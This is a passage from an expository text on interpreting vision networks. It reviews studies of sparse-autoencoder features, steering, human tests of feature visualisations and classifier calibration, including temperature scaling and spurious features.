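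Their scores also distinguished trained SAEs from an untrained one, which some established scores failed to do. The response to edits dropped almost to zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations. A widely used score for whether each SAE feature responds to similar images barely changed, and a score for how well an SAE preserves the similarities between images was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. However, every type of SAE matched the attributes much less closely than a simple classifier trained on the same CLIP outputs using the annotations, so the outputs contain information about the birds that the SAEs did not isolate.

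Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared measures that need no annotations. One of them was an automated interpretability score, which they adapted from research on language models:

1. Divide each photograph into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model describe every square.
2. Give a language model the captions from five photographs that strongly activate an SAE feature, along with the activation in each square, and ask what the SAE feature responds to.
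3. Give the language model that explanation and the captions from ten new photographs, five strongly activating and five random, and ask it to predict the activation in each square.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

A score near 1 means that the explanation predicts the activations well. To check the method, 16 people did the same task for two SAE features, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 photographs, their scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the language model's. With so few photographs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87, and two SAE features are little evidence for a method that Chiaburu and colleagues then applied to thousands of photographs.

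Researchers trained 27 sparse autoencoders (SAEs), covering three SAE types, three vision networks and three image collections. The SAEs accounted for 89% to 99% of the variation in the activations, but their average interpretability scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. These scores did not correlate strongly with any other measure. Only three pairs of measures were strongly correlated, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign from what was expected. For example, under the superposition hypothesis, one would expect few active SAE features and little overlap between directions, but the SAEs with the fewest active features had some of the most heavily overlapping directions.

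A low score may not mean that an SAE feature is uninterpretable, because the caption may leave out the detail the feature responds to. The SAEs with an L1 penalty were also hardly sparse, with about half of their features active at once, compared with well under 1% in the study of GoogLeNet's later modules. The poor agreement between the measures is still a good reason not to trust any one of them, and it makes tests with known answers, like the edited birds, more valuable.

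### Where an SAE feature is active, and why

People usually interpret an SAE feature by looking at the part of the photograph where it is most active. In a transformer this can be misleading, because attention moves information between patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe an SAE feature in CLIP that they named "Despair". In one picture its highest activation was on a patch of bare floor. When they traced the activation back through the network to the pixels, the main cause was spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature was active only when spilled pills appeared together with a frowning face.

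To test such tracings, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and added back the original's patches one at a time, beginning with those the tracing ranked highest. The SAE feature's activation recovered much faster than when they began with the patches where it had been most active. They also inspected 100 SAE features in each layer by hand. Very few features before the ninth layer were active in a different place from the cause of their activity, but about 14 were in layer 22, near the end of the network. Most SAE features are therefore active roughly where their cause is, but the exceptions include some of the most abstract, such as one for "three".

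### Naming SAE features by steering

Top-activating images can also suggest the wrong name, for SAE features as for units. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, tried an alternative that uses no photographs. They worked with vision-language models, in which a vision network passes its output to a language model that can answer questions about the picture. They gave the vision network a plain white image and added one SAE feature's direction d, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations h at every position in a layer:

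h → h + αd

For one SAE feature, a language model's description of the top-activating images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". When researchers intervened on the feature, a method called steering, the language model instead described a dense cluster of thin branches with small dark berries. Birds often sit on such branches, so they appear in many of the photographs.

Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 SAE features for which the two methods, steering and top-activating images, differed most on one measure of quality. For 125 of them, steering produced a description of a background, while the top-activating images, with a heatmap marking the active area, produced the name of an animal. When the researchers covered everything outside the active area instead of using a heatmap, the number of these mismatches fell to about 20. This remedy is easy, but for an SAE feature like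 "Despair" it would hide the pills and leave the floor. These 300 features had the largest differences, so mistakes of this kind are presumably rarer among SAE features in general.

On most measures, steering alone gave worse names. Ferrando and colleagues had an image generator draw pictures from each name, then checked how often such a picture activated the SAE feature more than a random photograph did. Guessing would give 50%. For Gemma 3, one of the two models they studied, steering scored 67.5%, top-activating images with heatmaps 79.1%, and the two combined 83.8%. The combination gave the best names overall but still produced animal names for 116 of the 300 SAE features, only nine fewer than the top-activating images alone.

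Steering also requires a language model that can process the vision network's output, and an ordinary classifier such as GoogLeNet has none. Researchers instead study GoogLeNet's SAE features using photographs and feature visualisation. In modules 4a to 4e, the visualisations were often so abstract that they made sense only next to photographs.

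## Can the pictures be trusted?

Researchers have tested feature visualisations in two ways. Some compare how a network processes the pictures with how it processes photographs. Others show people a unit's pictures and measure how well they can then predict the unit's activation.

### Does the network process the pictures like photographs?

If a network recognises cats partly by their whiskers and paws, a good picture for the "tabby cat" logit should raise it partly by activating the whisker and paw units. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked whether this happens in GoogLeNet. They made pictures for units in the final layer, because each of those units stands for a known class. They used the Fourier recipe of Olah and colleagues to make ten pictures for each of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes. By their estimate, comparing every photograph in all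 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. They also left out photographs that the network had misclassified.

For each pair of images, they ranked a layer's activations from lowest to highest and computed the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. In every layer, they took three averages:

- s, for two photographs of the same class
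- d, for two photographs of different classes
- v, for a photograph and a visualisation of the same class

They then put v on a scale on which 0 means "as similar as a different class" and 1 means "as similar as the same class":

scaled similarity = (v − d) / (s − d)

Suppose that in some layer, cat photographs have an average correlation of 0.30 with each other, 0.20 with airplane photographs, and 0.21 with cat visualisations. The scaled similarity is (0.21 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.1, so the visualisations are only a tenth of the way from an unrelated photograph to another photograph of a cat.

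The scaled similarity stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers. In many of these layers, the activations for a cat photograph were no closer to those for a cat visualisation than to those for a pizza. The similarity rose in the last third, but some rise is unavoidable there because the search built each picture to raise a logit that photographs of the class also raise. Two other measures of similarity gave the same results.

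The mismatch continued into the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. This is more serious than a mismatch in the first few layers alone, which would not matter much because a visualisation can have unusual colours and edges and still show the right object.

An ordinary change of subject or source is not enough to explain why the visualisations did so badly. Geirhos and colleagues recomputed s and d with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but differs enough to lower the accuracy of standard networks by 10 to 15%. NINCO contains only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same class from either collection were still much more similar to each other than a visualisation was to an ordinary ImageNet photograph.

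The check covered one network, one visualisation method and only units in the final layer, so it does not show how the network processes a picture made for a curve detector in module 3b. It also seems to compare activations position by position, since the largest layer contributes 802,816 numbers, one for each of 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions. If so, a picture with cat faces scattered all over it could get a low score even if it activated the right channels. Averaging each channel over its positions before the comparison would show how much position affects the score.

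A picture can also get a high score and still mislead viewers about what a unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a network whose training photographs always showed cows on grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass would get a high score, and viewers would probably conclude that the unit detects cows.

*Feature Accentuation* addresses this problem by starting from a photograph instead of noise. It reports that the network processes the resulting pictures through circuits like those it uses for ordinary photographs. Much of the original photograph remains, which makes this result less impressive, but it still suggests that the problem is with pictures built from noise rather than with all pictures made by optimisation.

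Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it, and always alongside other evidence such as photographs. They also showed that whoever controls a network's weights can make its visualisations misleading, so an outside auditor should not depend on them.

### What a maximum leaves open

A better regulariser might produce pictures that pass the similarity check, but Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general result that holds even if the search is perfect.

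Suppose the search finds the images with a unit's highest and lowest possible activations, and reports both activations. A viewer who knows only these two images and their activations has to predict the unit's activation for a new image. Guessing halfway between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any rule, there is a possible activation function with the same two extreme images and activations for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

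For example, suppose an image is a single pixel whose value x runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two units have activations x and x¹⁰. Both activations are lowest (0) for black and highest (1) for white, so a perfect search would produce identical pictures for the two units. But for a light grey pixel with x = 0.8, the first unit's activation is 0.8 and the second's is about 0.11. A prediction based only on the pictures would be the same for both units, so it would be wrong by about 0.35 or more for at least one of them. The pictures also don't show whether the activation for light grey is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

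The proof uses two functions made of straight lines. One stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises steadily to 1. The other rises steadily to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5, their values are 0 and 1, so any prediction for that point is wrong by at least 0.5, half the range, for one of them. A network with a single ReLU can compute either function, since between x = 0 and x = 1 the first equals ReLU(2x − 1) and the second equals 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x).

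The result holds for neural networks in general and for those that training can produce. Assuming that the activation only rises as the pixels get brighter doesn't help. Even when units compute weighted sums of pixels, two different units can have the same best and worst pictures. The two-pixel unit from earlier had activation 3x₁ + x₂. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the search has no penalty, its best picture is (1, 1), with an activation of 4, and its worst is (0, 0), with an activation of 0. A unit with activation x₁ + 3x₂ has the same best and worst pictures, with the same activations. But for the picture (1, 0), the first unit's activation is 3 and the second's is 1.

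In the earlier example, the search recovered the weights of 3x₁ + x₂ because a penalty on large values kept the picture from reaching the limit. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a penalty can help in this way. But to read the weights from the picture, a viewer must know from another source that the unit computes a weighted sum. It also helps to know that the activation can change only slightly between similar images, if the limit on that change is strict enough.

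The theorem would also apply to top-activating photographs. Two functions can have the same five or ten highest points and still differ greatly at points very close to them.

One objection is that the theorem describes the worst case. It proves that a unit with misleading extremes can exist, but not that training often produces one. Geirhos and colleagues agree that how often this happens is an open question, and think answering it would require a much better theory of what training produces. The functions in the proof are simple enough for a network to learn easily, which supports their concern.

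Another reply to the theorem is that a picture need not describe everything a unit does. In their work on GoogLeNet's early layers, Olah and colleagues use a visualisation as a label, much as a programmer gives a variable a memorable name. A picture of a curve is easier to remember than "unit 379". *Feature Visualization* had already warned that the method would never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself. This reply answers the theorem fairly well, since a label doesn't have to predict every activation. But *Feature Visualization* also made a stronger claim, that optimisation separates what causes a unit's behaviour from what merely accompanies the cause. If so, people who have seen the pictures should be able to predict how a unit responds when part of a photograph is hidden, and researchers can test this.

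### Can people predict activations from the pictures?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first experiment of this kind on units inside a network. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel on one side of a screen and nine with the lowest activations on the other. These reference images were either feature visualisations or photographs. Two new photographs appeared between them, one from each end of the channel's activation range. The participant had to choose the one with the higher activation, which guessing would get right half the time.

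The ten participants were right 82% of the time with visualisations and 92% of the time with photographs. They were also more confident and almost four seconds faster with photographs. They were close to chance without any reference images, so the visualisations clearly helped. But Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline, and were surprised that they helped more.

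A second experiment repeated the comparison with 23 people under varied conditions. With the same display as before, they scored 72% using visualisations and 91% using photographs. With just one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, they scored about 65% and 73%. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than the others. Channels that looked especially clear in published visualisations were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones, which counts against the suspicion that published examples make the method look better than it is.

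Participants disagreed about how intuitive the visualisations were. Some found them exhausting, and four said they did better when they trusted their first impression. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and could not tell how.

Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage, because the two images to choose between were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people want to understand how a network behaves on photographs. That is reasonable, but the 92% still doesn't show that people had identified the cause of the activation. If a channel detects tennis balls but its top-activating images all show dogs with them, a participant who wrongly concludes that it detects dogs will still tend to choose correctly, because the strongly activating photograph probably contains a dog as well.

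### Do the pictures show what causes an activation?

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), from the same group, later tested this directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two versions of each, covering a different part with a plain square 90 pixels wide. The square was placed where it lowered the activation most in one version and least in the other. Participants had to choose the version with the higher activation. If a photograph shows a dog and a ball and the channel responds only to the ball, covering the ball should lower the activation more, so someone who understands the channel should choose the version in which the ball is visible.

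The experiment covered 18 channels from nine layers. Each participant saw one of five kinds of reference material, with 50 people in each group:

- nine feature visualisations
- nine top-activating photographs
- a mixture of five photographs and four visualisations
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important area
- nothing at all

People who saw visualisations were right about 67% of the time, compared with 66% to 67% in the three groups that saw other reference images and 60% in the group that saw none. Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others, so the visualisations helped a little but showed no advantage over photographs.

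Participants may have got many of their answers right without needing the reference images. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that always choosing the version in which the main object was less covered would give 63% accuracy, as would always choosing the one in which the square hid the plainer area. Accuracy with the visualisations was only about four points higher. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the public.

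People did very well on one channel that seemed to respond to yellow and black together, but on most channels they were close to chance or just above it. They also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects. A square of fixed size often covers part of the cause together with part of something else. This makes the task harder whichever images people have seen, so it could hide a small advantage of visualisations, though it is unlikely to hide a large one.

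Both experiments used Olah and colleagues' method, and newer methods may do better. When Fel and colleagues ran the same task with covered photographs, pictures made with the newer method MACO helped people more. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), their test used two convolutional networks (VGG16 and ResNet50) and a vision transformer, and people's accuracy depended on both the network and the method.

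Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL's pictures on 58 people. In one task, participants rated how well a picture fitted a given word. In another, they rated how well a hidden unit's picture fitted photographs that activated it strongly. Finally, they described pictures in their own words, which is the hardest task because they get no hint of what they should see. VITAL did best overall, and in the description task its median score for similarity to the correct answer was more than 0.2 higher than for the earlier methods. The descriptions show that people recognised what VITAL's pictures showed, but not that they could have predicted the effect of covering part of a photograph. VITAL also has an advantage when people judge resemblance to photographs, because it is designed to imitate the activations that photographs produce.

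### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Larger networks than GoogLeNet might be easier to understand, because they have more units and less need to share them between unrelated features. They might also be harder, because the Fourier recipe works less well on them. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated Borowski and colleagues' two-photograph task on nine networks, including GoogLeNet, several larger convolutional networks, vision transformers and versions trained on 400 million images. They tested 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses, about 76,000 of which passed their quality checks.

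Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand. For every network, people scored about 80% with photographs as reference images and lower with visualisations. Their scores with visualisations tended to be lower still for the more accurate classifiers. People also scored lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the visualisations of transformers, because there was no generally accepted way to make them, but people did better with photographs on all the convolutional networks too.

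One of the nine was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which Engstrom and colleagues had found to give much clearer pictures. People who saw its visualisations did significantly better than those who saw an ordinary ResNet-50's, and better than those who saw any other network's except GoogLeNet's. Photographs still helped far more.

All these scores come from an easy version of the task, which uses one photograph from the very top of the unit's range and one from the very bottom. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder by choosing photographs at the 99th percentile, where only one photograph in a hundred activates the unit more. People's accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs, and fell almost to chance when they were visualisations. Accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, which the researchers tried only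 with reference photographs. The units that people found easiest at first were not always the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

This could be unfair if moderately strong activations had a different cause from the strongest ones, since no reference image would then show the relevant feature. A separate cause might produce a separate peak in the distribution of each unit's activations, but Zimmermann and colleagues found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This is fairly weak evidence against a separate cause, because activations from two causes can overlap and form one peak. But if some units do respond to different things at different strengths, that also limits what top-activating images can explain.

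The results varied a lot between units, and Geirhos and colleagues used this variation to test an idea suggested by their theorem. If simple functions are easier to predict from their extremes, people should do better on units whose activation behaves more like a weighted sum of pixels. For a weighted sum, the gradient points the same way at every step of the search, so they measured how much its direction changed for each unit. Across 84 GoogLeNet units, people did better when the gradient turned less during the first few steps, with a rank correlation of −0.36. A second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship with how well people did. They call the evidence preliminary, which is fair because only one of two reasonable measures showed a correlation.

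### When people can guess without understanding

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the two-photograph task. If the reference images that barely activate the unit are full of corn, and one of the two photographs also shows corn, participants can choose the other photograph without any idea of what the unit responds to.

To measure how much this helps, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of each unit's list of 50,000. These images contain almost no information about the unit, so accuracy should have fallen to 50%. It was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

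This matters most for comparisons between networks. The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, which made the ResNet-50 look easier to understand. If we subtract what people score with uninformative images, 23 points remain for the ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, so the order reverses. Comparing photographs with visualisations within one network is safer, because both groups can rule out the wrong answer in the same way. But the gap between a score and 50% overstates how much people understood, even for the 82% with visualisations in the first experiment.

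Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. They also tested SAE features instead of units, which can be polysemantic. For each feature, participants saw a MACO picture, nine top-activating photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active in those photographs. In the first task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the second, they described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

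The score for a click depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels with lower values than the clicked one, and m the share with lower values than the heatmap's average. For a click above the average,

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)

A click on a pixel of average value therefore scores 0.5, and a click on the highest scores close to 1. If activity is concentrated in a small area, most pixels are below the average, and m might be 0.7. A click on a pixel with a higher value than 85% of the others would then score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.75. For pixels below the average, a similar formula lowers the score from 0.5 towards 0. These formulas put SAE features with small and large active areas on the same scale.

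Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers. Two were trained on ImageNet's labels, and four were foundation models, which are networks trained on very large datasets so that others can adapt them to many tasks. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. In the table, the click score is out of 100. "Fit" is the similarity, as measured by CLIP, between people's descriptions and the parts of photographs where the SAE feature was most active. The fit expected by chance is 0.19. "Agreement" is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same SAE feature.

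| Network | Training | Click score | Fit | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | ImageNet labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

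ViT-B is about the same size as the four foundation models, and it scored higher than all of them for clicks, fit and agreement. The foundation models' lower scores aren't simply a result of being better at vision. Across the six networks, Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and either accuracy on ImageNet or performance at outlining objects. With only six networks, however, they could have missed even a fairly strong relationship.

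The study's design may have favoured the networks trained on labels. Those networks had learned to sort photographs into named classes, and Colin and colleagues chose the SAE features that contributed most to predicting those same classes. SAE features chosen differently might have given a smaller gap. The heatmaps also only estimate where an SAE feature is active. When the researchers scored the same clicks with a different kind of heatmap, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from about six points to about one, and DINOv3 and CLIP overtook the smaller ViT-S. ViT-B's advantage over DINOv2 and SigLIP looks solid, but its advantage over DINOv3 and CLIP is less certain.

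The best predictor of a network's scores was how concentrated its SAE features' activity was in the photographs. This concentration had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click scores. Viewers can easily point to an SAE feature that is active on one small part of an object, but if it is active over half the picture, they have to work out what all those areas share. DINOv3's training encourages local features, which may be why people located its SAE features better than DINOv2's.

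Every participant saw the MACO picture, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so the experiment cannot show how much the picture contributed. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they did. Average confidence differed only slightly between the six networks, but it was highest for DINOv2, whose SAE features had the lowest click score, the lowest agreement and the second-worst fit, after SigLIP's. Other researchers had treated DINOv2's features as a good example of interpretable features.

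## What does a confidence of 98% measure, and what does it leave out?

A classifier's confidence is easy to check because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 supply thousands of labelled photographs. We can collect every prediction that a classifier makes with 98% confidence and count how many are right. If 98% of them are, and the same match holds at 60%, 75% and every other level, the classifier is calibrated. For any level p,

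P(label is correct | confidence = p) = p

This probability describes the whole group of predictions that share a score. It also covers only the top label, so the 1.8% for "Eskimo dog" may be inaccurate even if the 98% for "Siberian husky" is calibrated.

Few predictions have exactly the same score, so researchers sort them into bins, often 15, and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

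ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at 98% confidence and gets 90 right, and makes another 100 at 60% and gets 58 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.08 and 0.02, and each bin holds half the predictions, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.05. This classifier is overconfident because its confidence is higher than its accuracy in both bins. An underconfident classifier has higher accuracy than confidence.

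The calibration error depends somewhat on how the researcher draws the bins, and overconfidence and underconfidence within one bin cancel out. A low error also doesn't make a classifier useful. A tenth of CIFAR-10's test images are cats, so a program that answered "cat, 10%" to every image would have a calibration error of zero.

### Temperature scaling

The usual way to correct a classifier's confidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. A temperature of 2 has this effect on the toy classifier from the first section:

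| Class | Logit | Score | Logit ÷ 2 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian husky | 6 | 97.8% | 3 | 83.4% |
| Eskimo dog | 2 | 1.8% | 1 | 11.3% |
| Tabby cat | 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.25 | 5.3% |

The husky's confidence falls from 98% to 83%, but the label stays the same because dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order. A temperature below 1 raises the confidence instead. At 0.5, the husky's would be 99.96%.

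Researchers choose T by keeping the network's weights fixed and finding the temperature that gives the lowest loss on labelled photographs kept out of training. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that there is exactly one best temperature as long as the network gets at least one of these photographs wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero and every confidence approaches 100%. Temperature scaling can therefore make a classifier more overconfident when there are too few photographs. They also prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits leaves every predicted label unchanged.

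### From overconfidence to underconfidence

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularized temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), after finding that the accurate networks of the time were overconfident. They compared LeNet, a small early convolutional network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its calibration error was more than three times as large.

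Guo and colleagues offer an explanation based on the training loss. Once a large network labels almost all of its training photographs correctly, it can still lower the loss by making its logits larger, because few wrong labels remain to be penalized more heavily. Doubling the toy classifier's logits, for example, would cut the loss on a husky photograph from about 0.02 to about 0.0004. On new photographs the network still makes mistakes, and it now makes them with higher confidence. In one training run on CIFAR-100, the loss on test images rose late in training while the share of wrong labels fell from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues also found larger calibration errors in deeper and wider networks, but did not claim to have shown what caused them.

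*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 networks from 16 families and found that several recent families, including vision transformers, were both accurate and well calibrated, so better accuracy no longer seemed to mean worse calibration. Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary ImageNet photographs but better calibrated on altered or unusual images. The amount of training data didn't explain the differences between families. After temperature scaling, one ResNet had a calibration error of about 0.018 whether its first round of training used 1.3 million images or 300 million.

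Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows some design ideas from transformers, was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.094. If its confidence was below its accuracy at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%.

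| Network and images | Source | Error before scaling | Error after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | Guo and colleagues | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | Guo and colleagues | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Guo and colleagues | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 0.094 | 0.016 |

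The two studies drew their bins differently, so small differences between their rows mean little. Hekler and colleagues tested only six networks and could not tell whether the underconfidence came from the networks' designs, the huge training sets or the measures against memorising. Still, a reader can't assume that a particular network is overconfident just because neural networks are said to be.

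The correction also depends on the photographs used to fit it. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperatures on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested the networks on copies with blur, fog and other damage at five levels of severity. Such a difference between the training images and those a classifier is later given is called distribution shift. It usually lowers accuracy more than confidence. The newer networks were underconfident, so this narrowed the gap between their confidence and their accuracy, and their calibration errors fell as the damage got worse. But correcting underconfidence raises the scores, which is the wrong adjustment once accuracy has dropped. At the highest severity, temperature scaling increased EVA's calibration error by 0.034.

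The convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers on each of four sets of medical images, and temperature scaling helped much less on three of those sets than it had on ImageNet.

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, give an example of how large a correction can be. They trained a convolutional network to tell vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10 and fitted a formula that turns its score x for "vehicle" into a calibrated probability:

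0.89 · x^0.17 / (0.89 · x^0.17 + (1 − x)^0.17)

For x = 0.98 this comes to about 0.63, so the network should have reported "vehicle, 63%" instead of "vehicle, 98%". Calibration can also be lost later, for instance when new types of vehicle appear. To detect this, a proposed running check compares each new score with the outcome and warns when the two diverge.

### Which label counts as correct?

All these measurements need a correct label for each photograph, but people sometimes disagree about the label. Researchers usually take a majority vote and treat the winning label as correct.

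Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that an adjustment can improve a network's calibration against majority labels while worsening it against individual annotators' labels. They made artificial data with three groups of points. Two groups were clear-cut, but 70% of the simulated annotators gave the third group one label and 30% gave it another. The majority label for the third group was always the same, so a network trained on majority labels could learn to predict it with nearly full confidence. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11% when they measured it against majority labels, but increased it from 6.26% to 9.64% when they measured it against labels drawn from individual annotators.

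The result was similar for real photographs. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images that many people had labelled, the best temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the full range of answers. Applied to the toy classifier's logits, these temperatures would give the husky 83% and 68%. Tao and colleagues found a remedy that needs only one person's answer for each image. They fit the temperature to that answer instead of the majority's. Across many images, the individual answers reproduce the disagreement that voting removes.

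Wrong labels cause a different error. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) studies this problem in medical images, where some labels come from software that reads doctors' reports. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a classifier that is right 98% of the time will agree with only about 78% of them, and a temperature fitted to those labels will make it underconfident. Whoever calibrates a classifier therefore has to decide whether a disagreement comes from a labeling error or real ambiguity, because the two need different corrections.

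### Camels and sand

Even with perfect labels and a calibration error of zero, the score does not show what the classifier relied on. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 desert photographs show a camel, and a classifier that responds only to sand labels all of them "camel" with 98% confidence. It is right 980 times, so it is perfectly calibrated on these photographs, and temperature scaling would not change its confidence.

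We can then give the same classifier photographs from another desert, where only half of them show camels. The sand looks the same, so the classifier again outputs "camel, 98%" every time, but now it is right only half the time. Its calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.48, although its weights and scores have not changed.

Here sand is a spurious feature, meaning something that often accompanies a class without being part of it and that the classifier uses as evidence. A real classifier would probably use both the sand and the animal. The logits show why the score cannot separate them. Suppose the logits are 6 for "camel", 2 for "horse" and 0.5 for "ship", which gives "camel" the familiar 98%. In one classifier, the animal contributes 5 to the camel logit and the sand contributes 1. In another, the animal contributes 1 and the sand 5. If the other two logits stay fixed, these are the scores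 for "camel":

| Photograph | Animal 5, sand 1 | Animal 1, sand 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Camel on sand | 98% | 98% |
| Camel without sand | 94% | 23% |
| Sand without a camel | 23% | 94% |

The softmax receives only the total, 6, so the two classifiers give the same score to a camel on sand. When the camel is not on sand, the first classifier still recognises it, but the second labels it "horse" with 63% confidence. The second also labels an empty dune "camel" with 94% confidence. Temperature scaling cannot distinguish the two classifiers, because any temperature changes both totals in the same way.

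A real logit has hundreds or thousands of contributions instead of two, and some of the units behind them may respond to both camels and sand. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) measure how much a single score leaves out. The last hidden layer of their vision transformer has 768 activations. For any given photograph, a small change to those activations noticeably affects the confidence only if it has a component along one particular direction. Small changes along the other 767 independent directions leave the confidence almost unchanged. Raising the animal's contribution by 0.1 and lowering the sand's by 0.1 is a change of this kind. The result holds only for small changes, because the direction that affects the confidence differs from photograph to photograph.

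### An average over different photographs

The 98% is an average over 1,000 photographs. Anyone can see that 980 of them show a camel and 20 do not. A person would give the first group a probability near 100% of showing a camel, and the second a probability near 0%.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls the resulting error the grouping loss. In its example, a calibrated classifier gives every patient in a group a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of them have it. But everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, and only 20% of the other half. The score would then be right on average, but too low for the first half and too high for the second.

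"Beyond Calibration: Estimating the Grouping Loss of Modern Neural Networks" tests 15 image classifiers for hidden groups of images that receive similar confidence scores but are classified with different accuracies. Within each confidence bin, the test uses the activations of the last hidden layer to split the images into regions with different accuracies, then checks the difference on images not used to make the split. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss, which measures these differences in accuracy. After recalibration, one ConvNeXt was still strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in the other. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the test found little or no grouping loss.

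That last result is mildly reassuring, but the method can undercount hidden groups because it separates photographs only if their activations differ. A classifier that responded only to sand would have the same activations with and without a camel, so the method would find no hidden groups and the classifier would pass.

Comparing calibration in different places is a better way to test whether a classifier relies on the sand. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that assigns some patients a 90% probability of illness. In one hospital, 85% of those patients are ill, and in another, 95% are. This difference suggests that the classifier relies on something whose link with the illness varies between hospitals, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays. Similarly, no single score for sand could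 be calibrated in both deserts.

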